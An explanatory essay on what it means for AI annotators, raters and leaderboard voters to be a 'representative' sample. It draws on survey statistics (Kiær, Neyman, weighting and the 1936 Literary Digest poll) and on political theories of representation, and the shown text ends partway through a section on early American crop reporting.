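# Representative samples in AI evaluation: what it means for annotators and evaluators to represent a population

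## What "representative" means and where AI evaluation relies on it

Companies that build AI systems rely on human judgement at two stages. During training, paid workers compare a model's answers, and their choices shape how the model behaves. Later, people compare the finished model with its rivals, and their votes determine the rankings. Nobody can ask every user, or everyone the system might affect, so the judgements of a few hundred or a few thousand people stand in for everyone else's. Researchers and companies often call such a group "representative". The word was used in politics before it was used in statistics, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed from both fields without settling on a definition.

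Prolific, a British company that recruits people for paid online studies, runs a public ranking of chatbots called HUMAINE. OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, and within a day more than 2,000 people in the UK and the United States had compared them with other models without knowing which was which. The three came 27th, 36th and 38th out of 54, behind several older OpenAI models, although they had done very well on tests of coding and security work. Bhatia (2026) defended the result in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, arguing that HUMAINE measures "what a representative sample of people prefer to talk to".

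Prolific ranks models built by others, but developers make similar claims about their own models. Microsoft AI announced in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that "users preferred" its new model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges were professional raters from Surge, a company that sells such evaluations and describes its pool as a mix of generalists and experts. Microsoft AI did not call them a representative sample, but inferring users' preferences from their choices is valid only if they choose as users would.

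To interpret a claim that a sample is representative, a reader needs to know which population it represents and in what respects. Prolific's participants live in the United States and Britain, but Tom's Guide presented an earlier HUMAINE ranking as the verdict of "the public" in *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*. Results differ slightly even between the two countries. Terra, the best placed of the new OpenAI models, averaged 24th across the American groups and 27th across the British ones. HUMAINE uses 22 demographic groups, which cover age, ethnicity and political views, but a sample could match a country on all of those and still differ from it in how often people use chatbots, or what for. Bhatia recommends the ranking to teams choosing a model for products that talk to the public, but it may not suit the choice of a model for a team of programmers.

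Some researchers partly explain what they mean by "representative" by naming the population. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 people and called them a representative sample of adult AI-assistant users in the United States. This group is smaller than "the public", and the claim is easier to check because Zou could weight the answers using outside figures on who has adopted the technology.

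### The judges and the test items

The target population is the set of people or cases that a claim is about, and a sample is the part of it that researchers examine. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A quota sample fills set proportions, such as half women and half men, with whoever is available. Companies such as Prolific recruit from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take paid studies.

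Researchers can get each group in the right proportion by dividing the population into groups and sampling within each one (stratification), or by adjusting the proportions after sampling (post-stratification). Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, cites an American mental-health survey whose core sample was 47.5% male when the national figure was 49.1%. Adjusting for sex alone means counting each man as about 1.03 people (49.1 divided by 47.5) and each woman as about 0.97.

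An annotator is a person whose judgement becomes a label or a training signal for an AI system. The best-known use of annotators is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the annotators liked long answers, the main model learns to give longer ones to every later user.

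An evaluator is a person whose judgement is used to score or rank a system. A benchmark may need few evaluators or none, because it is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A preference leaderboard relies on evaluators because it has no answer key. People see replies from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer, and a statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a ranking.

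An evaluation samples both the test items and the people who judge. In Microsoft AI's comparison, 1,276 tasks stood in for everything users might ask, and Surge's raters stood in for the users. A flaw in either sample can distort the result, and a good panel of judges can't correct for a skewed set of tasks.

HUMAINE shows how much a ranking can depend on the items. Its participants have everyday conversations, and when Prolific classified 116,000 of them in June 2026, about half were requests for information and fewer than 3% were requests for technical help. Both models usually handle these ordinary questions well enough, and roughly four in ten votes on task performance end in a tie, so people choose between the models on manner. Bhatia reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model built mainly for reasoning and technical work, ranks 42nd, while GPT-5.2 Chat, which the company tuned for conversation,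 ranks 11th. The same people might well have reversed that order if they had been given programming problems.

On many leaderboards, the sample of voters is hard to separate from the sample of prompts, because the voters write the prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* holds 128,287 comparisons in which each person judged replies to their own prompt, and almost no prompt recurs across different pairs of models. A change in who votes therefore also changes the prompts. Scale AI, which runs another leaderboard, interrupts users during their own conversations to offer them a comparison. According to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, users may decline before they see either reply, so they can't skip a comparison because they dislike the replies. People who don't want to make comparisons are still missing from the sample.

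A similar problem arises with benchmarks, where the sample is made up of data rather than people. Developers commonly split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. The held-out part is a fair sample of the dataset. But *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) points out that this doesn't establish whether the dataset resembles the setting where people will use the model, which is what most readers take "representative" to mean.

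### Nine meanings

The American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller studied what writers meant by "representative" in four papers on "representative sampling", published in 1979 and 1980. *The William Kruskal Legacy* (Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur, 2007) includes them among Kruskal's landmark work. Three of the papers surveyed how the word was used in non-scientific writing, in sciences other than statistics, and in statistics. The fourth traced the history of the idea from 1895 to 1939. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) counts nine interpretations in all.

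| Meaning | What the writer claims | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | The data are good; no reason follows | A team describes its quiz questions as representative of all questions about time |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing pushed particular kinds of people in or out | A company picks evaluators by lottery from its full list of users, and all of them reply |
| Miniature of the population | The sample has the population's proportions | A panel of raters has the country's mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups |
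| Typical or ideal case | One member can stand for a group | A tester writes prompts in the manner of an "average user" |
| Coverage | Every relevant kind appears, in whatever numbers | A test of a voice assistant includes some speakers of each regional accent |
| Vague term, made precise later | The details come further on | A company advertises "representative" raters and lists its quotas in an appendix |
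| A specific sampling method | The word names a procedure | Researchers use "representative" as shorthand for a stratified random sample of chat logs |
| Permits good estimation | The sample yields an accurate figure for the population | A panel is too young, but after reweighting its votes give the right win rate |
| Good enough for a particular purpose | The sample settles this one question | Twelve testers all obtain dangerous instructions, which proves that a safeguard can fail |

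Schouten and colleagues note that three of the meanings correspond to familiar ways of choosing people. Probability sampling aims for the absence of selective forces, and quota sampling aims for a miniature of the population. Purposive sampling, in which researchers choose cases by judgement, corresponds to the typical or ideal case. By 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman had already given up on defining a representative sample and applied the word "representative" to sampling methods instead.

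HUMAINE's claim to be representative rests mostly on its sample being a miniature of the population, and partly on estimation. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), the study behind the leaderboard, describes 23,404 participants and a ranking that Prolific adjusts to census data by post-stratification. Selective forces still affect the sample, because everyone who votes first chose to join a panel that pays people to take part in studies.

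Machine-learning researchers who publish datasets aim for coverage more often than for a miniature. For *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in one track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading conference in the field, and noted every sense in which each paper treated its data as representative. All 108 used the "made precise later" sense, referring to a sampling method that they specified elsewhere. Coverage appeared in 66 papers and the miniature in 15. Ten papers used acclaim, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard advise against because nobody can measure it.

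A reader used to opinion polls probably expects a representative sample to be a miniature of the population, but one built for coverage can give a different result. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users are blind, and that 500 evaluators compare model A with model B. Model A wins 30% of the time among blind users, because its layout works badly with their screen readers, and 55% of the time among everyone else. A miniature contains 10 blind evaluators and gives A 54.5% of the votes. A panel built for coverage might include 100, which gives A 50%. Both panels can be called "representative". The miniature gives the better estimate of the overall vote, but ten people are too few to reveal the fault with screen readers. The larger group would reveal it, and reweighting the votes to match the user population would then recover the overall figure. Some designers of test sets go further and give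 every subgroup equal numbers.

### Why the word "can rarely stand alone"

Chasalow and Levy therefore conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone". They argue that a writer who uses the word without saying of whom, and in what way, gives the authority of statistics to a claim that nobody can test. They do not propose a best definition.

If a sample matched the population on everything, no one would have to specify which characteristics it should match. Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who proposed representative sampling to an international congress in 1895, came close to promising such a sample. He compared the population to a large barrel and the sample to a small one. If every test finds the same mixture in both, then whatever else turns up in the small barrel is presumably in the large one too.

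Chasalow and Levy give several reasons why no sample can meet this standard. Nobody can check every variable, because the population's figures for most of them are unknown, and there would be little need for a sample if they were known. The sample would also have to match the population on combinations of variables. A panel can be half women and half men, and half under forty and half over, and still contain no women over forty. Five traits with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, more than a panel of 1,000 people can cover. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2020 project to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race with gender left too few pictures.

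The least practical objection is that representation leads to a regress. If a country contains a perfect miniature of itself, the miniature should contain a miniature too, and so on down to a group too small to represent anything. Jorge Luis Borges's short story "The Congress" illustrates the general difficulty of representation. In it, a committee sets out to represent all of humanity, cannot decide whether one delegate stands for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and finally finds that the only perfect congress is the world itself.

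A miniature of the population doesn't have to match it on irrelevant features such as red beards, and Zhao asks only for balance on the relevant ones. Which features are relevant depends on the question. Age might affect which chatbot people find pleasant but not whether they notice an arithmetic error, so a panel balanced on age could suit the first judgement but be unbalanced on some other trait that matters for the second. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) gives the general rule that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another.

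People also choose the features for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life" but wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, a makeup they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They then left Muncie's Black residents out of their results, and newspapers received the book as a portrait of America.

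Representatives sometimes should not be typical of the people they represent. From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers to estimate the harvest in their own districts, and valued them for being better judges than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after inaccurate reports, it began asking farmers only about their own farms. Chasalow and Levy observe that being exceptional then became a defect. Similarly, a Surge expert rater who catches a subtle mistake is a good guide to which answer is right, but may be a poor guide to which answer ordinary users would prefer. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin made a related distinction between representing people by being like them and representing them in other ways.

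Survey researchers disagree about when to use the word "representative". *Representativeness of surveys and its analysis* (2021), a guide for survey researchers, recommends either avoiding the word or explaining it and using it only for probability samples, which would rule out Prolific's panel. Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, would allow it whenever the estimate generalises to the target population, whether through sampling or later adjustment. On that view, Prolific may be justified in using the word if its reweighting works.

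Chasalow and Levy advise using "representative" sparingly and saying what the sample is representative of. This advice is easier to follow than a ban on the word, and takes little effort for a company that already knows how it found its raters. Prolific's claim would then be roughly that people from a paid panel in the UK and the United States, reweighted to match census figures, preferred these models for everyday conversation in July 2026. A company whose customers are programmers, or live in Kenya, could see that the ranking was not about its customers.

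## Statistical theory: is a sample representative because of how it was drawn or what it contains?

Prolific could defend HUMAINE's panel by describing how it found the participants, or by showing that they match the population on age, ethnicity and politics. Statisticians have argued since the 1890s about which kind of evidence makes a sample representative. On the design-based account, it depends on how researchers drew the sample, ideally at random. The model-based account instead requires the sample to be balanced on the features that affect the answer, however its members were chosen. Zhao observes that Kiær, the Norwegian pioneer of sampling, relied on both ideas without separating them.

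### Kiær's two surveys

One of the two recent Norwegian surveys that Kiær described in *Den repræsentative undersøgelsesmethode* (1897) was a study of incomes. Clerks took the 1891 census forms from 128 rural districts and 23 towns and selected the men aged 17, 22, 27 and so on whose names began with certain letters, which gave a sample of 11,427 men. Kiær thought that a man's initial had nothing to do with his occupation or class, so choosing by initial would work like drawing lots.

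A parliamentary commission on pensions took a different approach to its survey, which was meant to cover about 80,000 adults. Its staff picked rural districts so that farming, fishing, forestry and manufacturing would each have their proper share. Enumerators had to follow set routes and visit rich and poor households as well as typical middle-class ones. Staff also held back some forms so that they could add people from any underrepresented occupation.

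Kiær wanted a sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the country, and he checked both surveys against the census. They matched it well on occupation. But among men in the towns, 60% of the commission's sample were married, against 53% in the census, and at ages 25 to 30 the figures were 61% and 47%. Kiær guessed that young bachelors had often been out when the enumerators called. The income sample came closer on marriage, but it did not represent the older age groups properly, because the clerks had picked ages such as 62 and 67, and older people tended to round their age to 60 or 70.

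Most of the statisticians who spoke against Kiær at their 1895 congress in Berne had a more basic objection. Georg von Mayr, from Bavaria, argued that nobody should calculate what they could observe, and that a partial survey described only the area it covered. Kiær replied that for many questions, such as how much people drank, no country could afford to ask everyone. He also held that a small representative sample was better than a much larger unrepresentative one, which an American magazine illustrated forty years later.

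By the 1920s the use of samples was no longer in serious dispute. The English statistician Arthur Bowley had surveyed the town of Reading in 1912 by taking houses at regular intervals from a list. Rao and Fuller (2017) note in *Sample survey theory and methods* that he insisted on complete lists and equal chances of selection. In 1926 a commission of the International Statistical Institute endorsed both random selection and purposive selection. In purposive selection, researchers choose whole groups, such as districts, so that the groups together match the population on features already known from a census.

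Purposive selection works when the known features are closely related to the unknown one. Chasalow and Levy repeat a classroom example in which someone estimates the average length of people's right arms by measuring the right arms of people whose left arms are of average length. Few social characteristics are as closely related as the lengths of a person's two arms.

### Neyman moves the word from the sample to the method

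Neyman (1934) argued in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that the commission had been wrong to treat the two methods as equals. His main evidence came from Italy, where the government was about to destroy the original forms of the 1921 census and the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose a sample to keep. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages on seven features, including the birth rate, agreed with the national figures. The sample matched those seven averages well, but it was often poor on other features, and it got the spread of values wrong even on the chosen seven.

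Neyman gave two reasons for the failure. The Italian method assumes that the unknown feature has a straight-line relationship with the known ones, but when he plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the line was far from straight. The districts were also few and very large. Neyman compared this to staking £100 on one bet, when a hundred £1 bets would almost always leave the gambler within about £20 of where he started.

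Gini and Galvani had come to doubt whether anyone could give a precise meaning to "a generally representative sample". Neyman's answer was to define a representative method instead. Suppose that researchers want to know some figure X for a population, such as the share of users who find an answer harmful. From any sample Σ that they might draw, they calculate a lower limit X₁(Σ) and an upper limit X₂(Σ), and they state that

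X₁(Σ) ≤ X ≤ X₂(Σ).

Neyman introduced the term "confidence interval" for the range between the limits. He called a sampling method representative if these intervals miss the true population value no more often than a rate fixed in advance, say 5% of the time, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Random sampling meets this definition, but purposive selection does not, because its error rate depends on assumptions, such as the straight line, that nobody can check without surveying everyone.

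A representative method can therefore produce a sample that looks nothing like the population, as Neyman accepted. For a survey of Polish workers, he had recommended dividing the country into 113 strata and drawing small census districts at random within each, for a total of 1,621 out of 123,383. He could not check the results when he wrote, because Poland had not yet published the relevant figures from its 1931 census. He said that his advice would have been sound even if chance had produced bad results, because he could calculate how large the error was likely to be. A purposive sample may also be perfectly accurate without being representative in Neyman's sense, and he attributed such successes to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

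Calling a sample representative because of how it was drawn is strange to anyone working with a particular sample. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Frederick Stephan, who said in 1939 that the long run is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw".

### The polls of 1936 and 1948

The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1920 to 1932 by posting out ballots and counting the replies. In 1936 it posted 10 million, mostly to people in telephone directories and car registration records, and about 2.4 million came back. The final count, which the website History Matters reproduces, was 1,293,669 for Alf Landon and 972,897 for Franklin Roosevelt. Landon had 57% of the votes for the two men in the poll, but 38% in the election. The conventional margin of error for a sample of that size is less than a tenth of a percentage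 point.

The usual explanation is that people with telephones and cars were richer than average during the Depression and more likely to vote Republican. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, in the section *Representation*, calls this coverage bias because the list left out voters who differed from those on it. Salganik also identifies non-response bias, because only 24% of the people who received a ballot returned it and Landon's supporters were more eager to reply. Historians of polling disagree about how much of the error each bias explains. Zhao cites a 1976 article by Maurice Bryson that blames non-response, and Lusinchi, in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, also questions whether car and telephone owners were to blame. The disagreement matters in practice because a better list would have fixed only the coverage bias.

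In *Bit by Bit*, Salganik argues that a sample that isn't random can still be informative, although textbooks often use the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll to teach the opposite. He criticizes the magazine for ignoring how it had collected its ballots, and even taking pride in not having "weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted" them. The *Digest* had asked people how they voted in 1932. Weighting the 1936 ballots by their answers would have produced a forecast of a Roosevelt victory, although still with a large error.

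George Gallup, whose much smaller poll had picked Roosevelt, said that the *Digest* should have cared about representativeness rather than size. Gallup used quota samples, which let interviewers choose which people to approach. In 1948 he and the other leading pollsters wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. Chasalow and Levy draw on the historian Sarah Igo, who found that Gallup's early polls included too few Black Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because they didn't fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. Quotas were only partly to blame for the 1948 error, since the pollsters also stopped interviewing too early to catch late changes of mind. But Neyman's objection still applies to quota samples, because even if one picks the right winner, as Gallup's did in 1936, there is no way to calculate how far off its figures might be.

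Many online panels that companies use to evaluate AI have both weaknesses. Their members chose to join, much as recipients of the *Digest*'s ballots chose whether to reply, and the quotas control only the features the company thought to measure.

### Weighting, with 100 raters

An invented example shows what weights can and can't do. Suppose an AI company wants to know what share of its users find a certain answer harmful, and it can afford 100 raters. Group A makes up 80% of the users, and 30% of its members find the answer harmful. Group B makes up the other 20%, and 70% of its members find it harmful. The true share is therefore 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%.

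Suppose first that it can draw users at random within each group and that everyone it picks takes part. It might take 80 raters from A and 20 from B, which is proportionate allocation. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, roughly the amount by which an estimate typically misses because of the luck of the draw. For a yes-or-no question, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in both groups here. The standard error of the overall figure is

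√(0.8² × 0.21/80 + 0.2² × 0.21/20) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. A random draw of 100 users without any stratification would give 4.9, so stratifying has helped slightly. The estimate for group B on its own is much shakier, because it comes from 20 people and has a standard error of 10.2 points. The company could easily find that 60% of B objects, or 80%.

If the company takes 50 raters from each group instead, the standard error for B falls to 6.5 points. But half the raters now come from a group that makes up a fifth of the users. On average, 15 of the A raters and 35 of the B raters will call the answer harmful, or 50% of the sample.

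Weighting each rater by the inverse of their chance of selection corrects this. If the company has 10,000 users, it picked 50 of the 8,000 in group A and 50 of the 2,000 in group B, so each A rater stands for 160 users and each B rater for 40. The weighted count is 15 × 160 + 35 × 40 = 3,800 users out of 10,000, which is 38% again. The standard error of the overall figure is 5.3 points, a little larger than with proportionate allocation. A company that cares most about the overall figure should take 80 raters from A and 20 from B, and one that also needs to know what B thinks should probably take 50 from each.

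Neyman showed that the best split for estimating the overall figure makes the number of raters from each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the spread (the standard deviation) of its answers. The spread is the same in A and B, so 80 and 20 is best here. If 5% of A and 50% of B found the answer harmful, A would be nearly unanimous, so the company would need fewer raters from A and the best split would be about 64 and 36.

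Now suppose the company can't draw anyone at random and has to rely on volunteers, 95% of them from group A and 5% from group B. Without weights, the expected result is 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 32%. Post-stratification corrects the proportions by counting each A volunteer as 80/95, or about 0.84, of a person and each B volunteer as 20/5, or 4, people. This brings the expected result back to 38%.

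The calculation looks the same as before, but the weights now come from comparing the volunteers with the population, rather than from selection chances set by the company. These weights give the right answer only if the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group. Perhaps the members of B who mind such answers most avoid AI studies, and only 50% of B's volunteers call the answer harmful. The weighted figure is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%. The unweighted figure would have been 31%, so weighting has removed three of the seven points of error. The company can't detect the other four from its data, and recruiting 100,000 more volunteers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it at about 34%.

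### The model-based reply

Post-stratification is standard practice even with random samples, and Zhao argues that the design-based account can't explain why. If the draw alone justifies the conclusion, researchers have no reason to correct the sample afterwards. They do so because a random draw keeps their preferences out of the selection but can still produce an unbalanced sample by chance. Without a theory of what to correct, they make inconsistent choices. The American mental-health survey adjusted its results for sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and whether people lived in a town. A similar German survey used sex, age, marital status and employment, and an Australian one made no such adjustment. Zhao found little explanation for any of these choices.

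If researchers draw names at random and a quarter of the people reply, this non-response makes people's chances of ending up in the sample different from those the researchers planned. Researchers can follow up with the people who didn't reply, perhaps with a shorter questionnaire or a visit, but they usually still have to assume that the people who remain missing resemble those who answered.

From the late 1960s, the American statistician Richard Royall developed an alternative theory, which Zhao adopts. Royall treated sampling as a prediction problem, in which researchers use the answers of the people in the sample to predict everyone else's. Design-based statisticians consider a sample informative because a lottery could just as easily have picked other people, whereas Royall required only that the sampled people be similar to the others in whatever affects the answer. Someone who knows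 how wealth is related to life expectancy, for example, can use a sample of mostly rich people to estimate average life expectancy for the whole country. This assumes, among other things, that the relationship found among the rich also holds among the poor.

Neyman had attacked such assumptions. Royall and Jay Herson replied in 1973 that balance offers some protection when the assumptions are wrong. They call a sample balanced if every variable that the answer depends on has the same average in the sample as in the population. For example, if the answer X depends on wealth Y through a straight line, X = a + bY, then a sample with the right average wealth also has the right average X, even if the researchers don't know a or b.

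A sample can match the population's average and still give a wrong estimate. Zhao imagines a study of how much money people would share with a stranger, in which the participants come only from the top and bottom of the wealth scale but together have the country's average wealth. The estimate will be right if generosity rises or falls steadily with wealth, but too low if people in the middle are the most generous. For Zhao, the advantage of the model-based account is that researchers have to state their assumption about this relationship, so critics can dispute it.

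### Students and Westerners

Zhao's main concern is psychology, where researchers often make claims about all human beings after testing whoever is nearby. In 1980, American undergraduates were the participants in 70% of the studies in one leading social psychology journal and 81% in two others. In two evolutionary psychology journals, 79% of the samples published in 2015 and 2016 came from North America or Europe. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues called these participants WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They argued that such people often differ from the rest of the world in how they behave in games about sharing money and in whether they are fooled by an optical illusion. Other researchers dispute the evidence on the illusion.

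Zhao blames the design-based account for the lack of progress. No research team can draw a random sample of humanity, and if only random selection justifies a conclusion, all other samples are equally bad and there is no point in improving them. This may be part of the reason, but students are also cheap to recruit and live near the laboratory, which would be enough to explain why researchers keep using them.

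Zhao proposes that researchers pick a few features they have reason to think affect the result, balance the sample on those if they can, and report them with the reasons. Researchers currently seem to follow custom in what they report. Of the studies that *Psychological Science* published in 2014, 75% reported the participants' gender and 8% their socioeconomic status. On Zhao's approach, a sample of students is not always bad. The economist Simon Gächter has argued that students are informative subjects for testing economic theories that are supposed to hold for everyone.

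Zhao also claims that small studies can make up for each other's gaps. If one study balances its sample on wealth, another balances on age, and their results are very similar, Zhao concludes that a study balanced on both would have found the same. This doesn't follow. Suppose the study balanced on wealth tested only young people and the study balanced on age tested only rich people. Neither study includes anyone who is both old and poor, so if only those people differ, both studies will give the same wrong answer.

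### What nobody thought to balance

The statistician Margaret Hogg, quoted by Chasalow and Levy, made the design-based objection that only a random sample allows an argument "from representativeness which has been tested, to representativeness where no test is possible". A random draw tends to balance a sample on every feature, including those nobody has measured or thought of, and statisticians can calculate how large the remaining imbalance is likely to be. Deliberate balancing works only for the features the researcher chooses and those closely correlated with them. The Norwegian commission, for example, balanced its sample on occupation but got too many married men.

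Zhao concedes that researchers often study something because they don't know what it depends on, so they can't be sure they have balanced the right things. Morris Hansen and colleagues argued in 1983 that errors in a model can be hard to detect and still bias the result badly. Zhao treats this as the main challenge to the model-based account.

Hogg's argument seems decisive for anyone who can draw at random and get nearly everyone to answer, and adjusting the sample afterwards is a useful extra. But when companies recruit AI raters from opt-in panels, people outside the panel have no chance of selection, and as Zhao points out, no weight can make that chance positive. These companies therefore need a model-based argument. Showing that the raters match the census on age and sex is only part of that argument. The company also has to give some reason to believe that age and sex affect the judgement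 in question, and that people who join panels judge much as people of the same age and sex who don't.

### Epidemiologists who would rather not have a representative sample

Both accounts assume that a representative sample is worth having, which the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and colleagues denied for much of science in a dispute that Chasalow and Levy describe briefly. They complained that researchers revere representativeness "along with motherhood, apple pie and statistical significance". They argued that opinion polls and public-health planning may need representative samples, but studies of how nature works do not. The best-known study of smoking and lung cancer, for example, followed British doctors, who were not typical of the population, yet most people now accept that tobacco harms others too.

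Their critics defended a wider role for representative samples and objected to ranking one of the two kinds of work above the other. They held that describing how common a disease is, and among whom, is also science, so the two sides disagreed partly about the purpose of epidemiology.

Whether a sample needs to match the population also depends partly on whether an effect is the same for everyone. Suppose the company in the earlier example adds a warning to its answer, which lowers the share of people who find it harmful by 5 percentage points in group A and 25 in group B. The average effect among all users is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points. Among the volunteers, 95% of whom come from A, it is 6 points. Both samples show that the warning helps, but estimating its average effect on all users requires the right proportions or weights. If the effect had been 5 points in both groups, any mix of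 the two would have given the same average.

Rothman's argument is therefore strongest for researchers who want to know whether something has an effect, or how it works, and who have reason to think it works in much the same way in everyone. If they suspect it doesn't, they will learn more from equal numbers of people from each group than from a sample that matches the population's proportions. The argument is of little use to a company that publishes the percentage of people who prefer its model, because that percentage describes a population, and Rothman and colleagues accepted that such descriptions may need a representative sample.

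## Political theory: standing for people by likeness, by authority or by acting for them

Opinion pollsters need a sample that describes the population accurately. Members of a parliament make decisions that bind other people, so political theorists ask who gave them that power and whose interests they serve. People who rate AI systems resemble both poll respondents and members of a parliament, because their ratings describe what people prefer and, when used in training, help determine how a model treats everyone who uses it. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) begins its account of representation with two political theorists, Hanna Pitkin and Philip Pettit.

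### Pitkin's four kinds of representation

Most later work on political representation begins with Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In a later lecture, Pitkin described the core of the concept as a person or thing being present in some non-literal sense while literally absent. Pitkin distinguished four ways to make absent people present, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out.

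Formal representation depends on procedures. Authorisation is the process, such as an election, that gives representatives their position. Accountability is the power of the people they represent to punish or remove them. A politician who wins a fair election is a formal representative even if he does the job badly. Descriptive representation depends on resemblance and is judged by how accurate the likeness is. Symbolic representation depends on acceptance, so a king can stand for a nation as long as its people feel that he does. Substantive representation means acting for people and is judged by whether the representative serves their interests.

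Someone can represent people in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose an AI company hires 500 raters whose ages, sexes and incomes match the country's. They represent the country descriptively, but the public didn't choose them and can't dismiss them, and few people know they exist. Their instructions also probably ask which answer they like, rather than which would be best for the public.

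Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like. She objected to likeness mainly because it left "no room for representation as accountability". Voters can ask a politician to justify a decision, but it makes little sense to ask someone to justify being typical. She thought representing people meant acting in their interest and "in a manner responsive to them".

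These two requirements can conflict. On one traditional view, which the encyclopedia associates with James Madison, representatives are delegates who carry out their constituents' wishes. On another, they are trustees who follow their own judgement, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774. Pitkin wanted to keep something of both views, so that representatives exercise judgement but the people they represent do not normally object to the result. Being similar to those people may help representatives achieve this, but does not guarantee it.

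### When likeness matters

Anne Phillips, a British political theorist, replied to Pitkin with four arguments for what she called the politics of presence. She argued that people from a disadvantaged group gain confidence from seeing one of its members in office, and that having such members there partly makes up for past injustice. She also argued that more people may take part in politics if those in power are more varied. Her fourth argument, that representatives from excluded groups raise interests everyone else has overlooked, applies most directly to testing AI. Sighted evaluators might want a chatbot to work well for blind people and still not notice that screen readers can't read its layout properly.

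Jane Mansbridge, an American political scientist, considers likeness "a contingent good" that matters in four circumstances. Two of these affect how well representatives do their job. If a group has good reason to mistrust outsiders, its members may speak openly only to one of their own. And if a group has not yet worked out what it wants, its representatives have to rely on their own reactions, so it matters who they are. An outsider can press for a trade union's published demands, but there is no such list for how a chatbot should talk to someone who has just lost a parent. The other two circumstances concern how people see the government, and arise when others have doubted that a group is fit to rule or when past discrimination has made its members regard the system as illegitimate.

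Mansbridge also partly answers Pitkin on accountability. If voters pick someone who already wants what they want, they have less need to threaten that person with removal. The representative still owes them an explanation, but voters can put more effort into choosing well and less into supervision.

Representation by likeness works only if the representative also resembles the group on the question at hand. Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. A panel that fills its quota for an ethnic group with three people has the same problem, since the three may agree with each other but with few other members of the group.

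Pettit's distinction between responsive and indicative representatives explains what likeness can contribute. A responsive representative, such as an elected politician, follows the voters' views and has a reason to change position when they do. An indicative representative provides evidence of what the people represented would think. If ordinary people chosen at random hear the arguments and reach a conclusion, others can infer that they would probably have reached it too. Indicative representatives therefore shouldn't try to please anyone. A juror who followed the newspapers would be more responsive to the public but would no longer show what an ordinary person makes of the evidence.

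Michael Saward instead treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience. A maker claims that a subject stands for an object, which is an idea of some real group of people. In HUMAINE, Prolific is the maker, its panel is the subject, and the object is "the public", an idea of the population of Britain and the United States. The audience includes companies choosing a chatbot. On Saward's view, the panel becomes a representative only if the audience accepts the claim.

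The philosopher Wendy Salkin also argues that audiences can make people into representatives, even without their knowledge. Someone who joined a paid panel to earn extra money, for example, may not know that readers treat their answers as speaking for the nation. Salkin stresses that being treated as a representative gives people influence but does not authorise them. It isn't evidence of accuracy either, since newspapers accepted the *Literary Digest* poll until the election result contradicted it.

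Thomas Fossen amends Saward's theory in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) by separating two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents a client by acting for them, while a painting represents a general as a hero by portraying him that way. People can object that the lawyer had no permission to act, or that the portrait is false. A ranking of chatbots mainly portrays the public as people who prefer one model to another, so the first question is whether that portrayal is true. Permission becomes important when a company lets a sample decide something.

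### From trusted neighbours to sampled farms

American crop statistics began with representatives chosen for their skill. In 1862, speculators were spreading false reports about the harvest that farmers could not check. Chasalow and Levy describe how the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to meet and choose a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops. A few hundred reports would give a rough national average. In Pitkin's terms, the reporters had a kind of authorisation from their neighbours and acted in the farmers' interest, though nobody expected them to be typical.

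The new Department of Agriculture soon took over the method and kept long relationships with its volunteers. Time magazine once put their number at 120,000 and said the Secretary of Agriculture locked their reports in a safe so that speculators couldn't profit from a leak.

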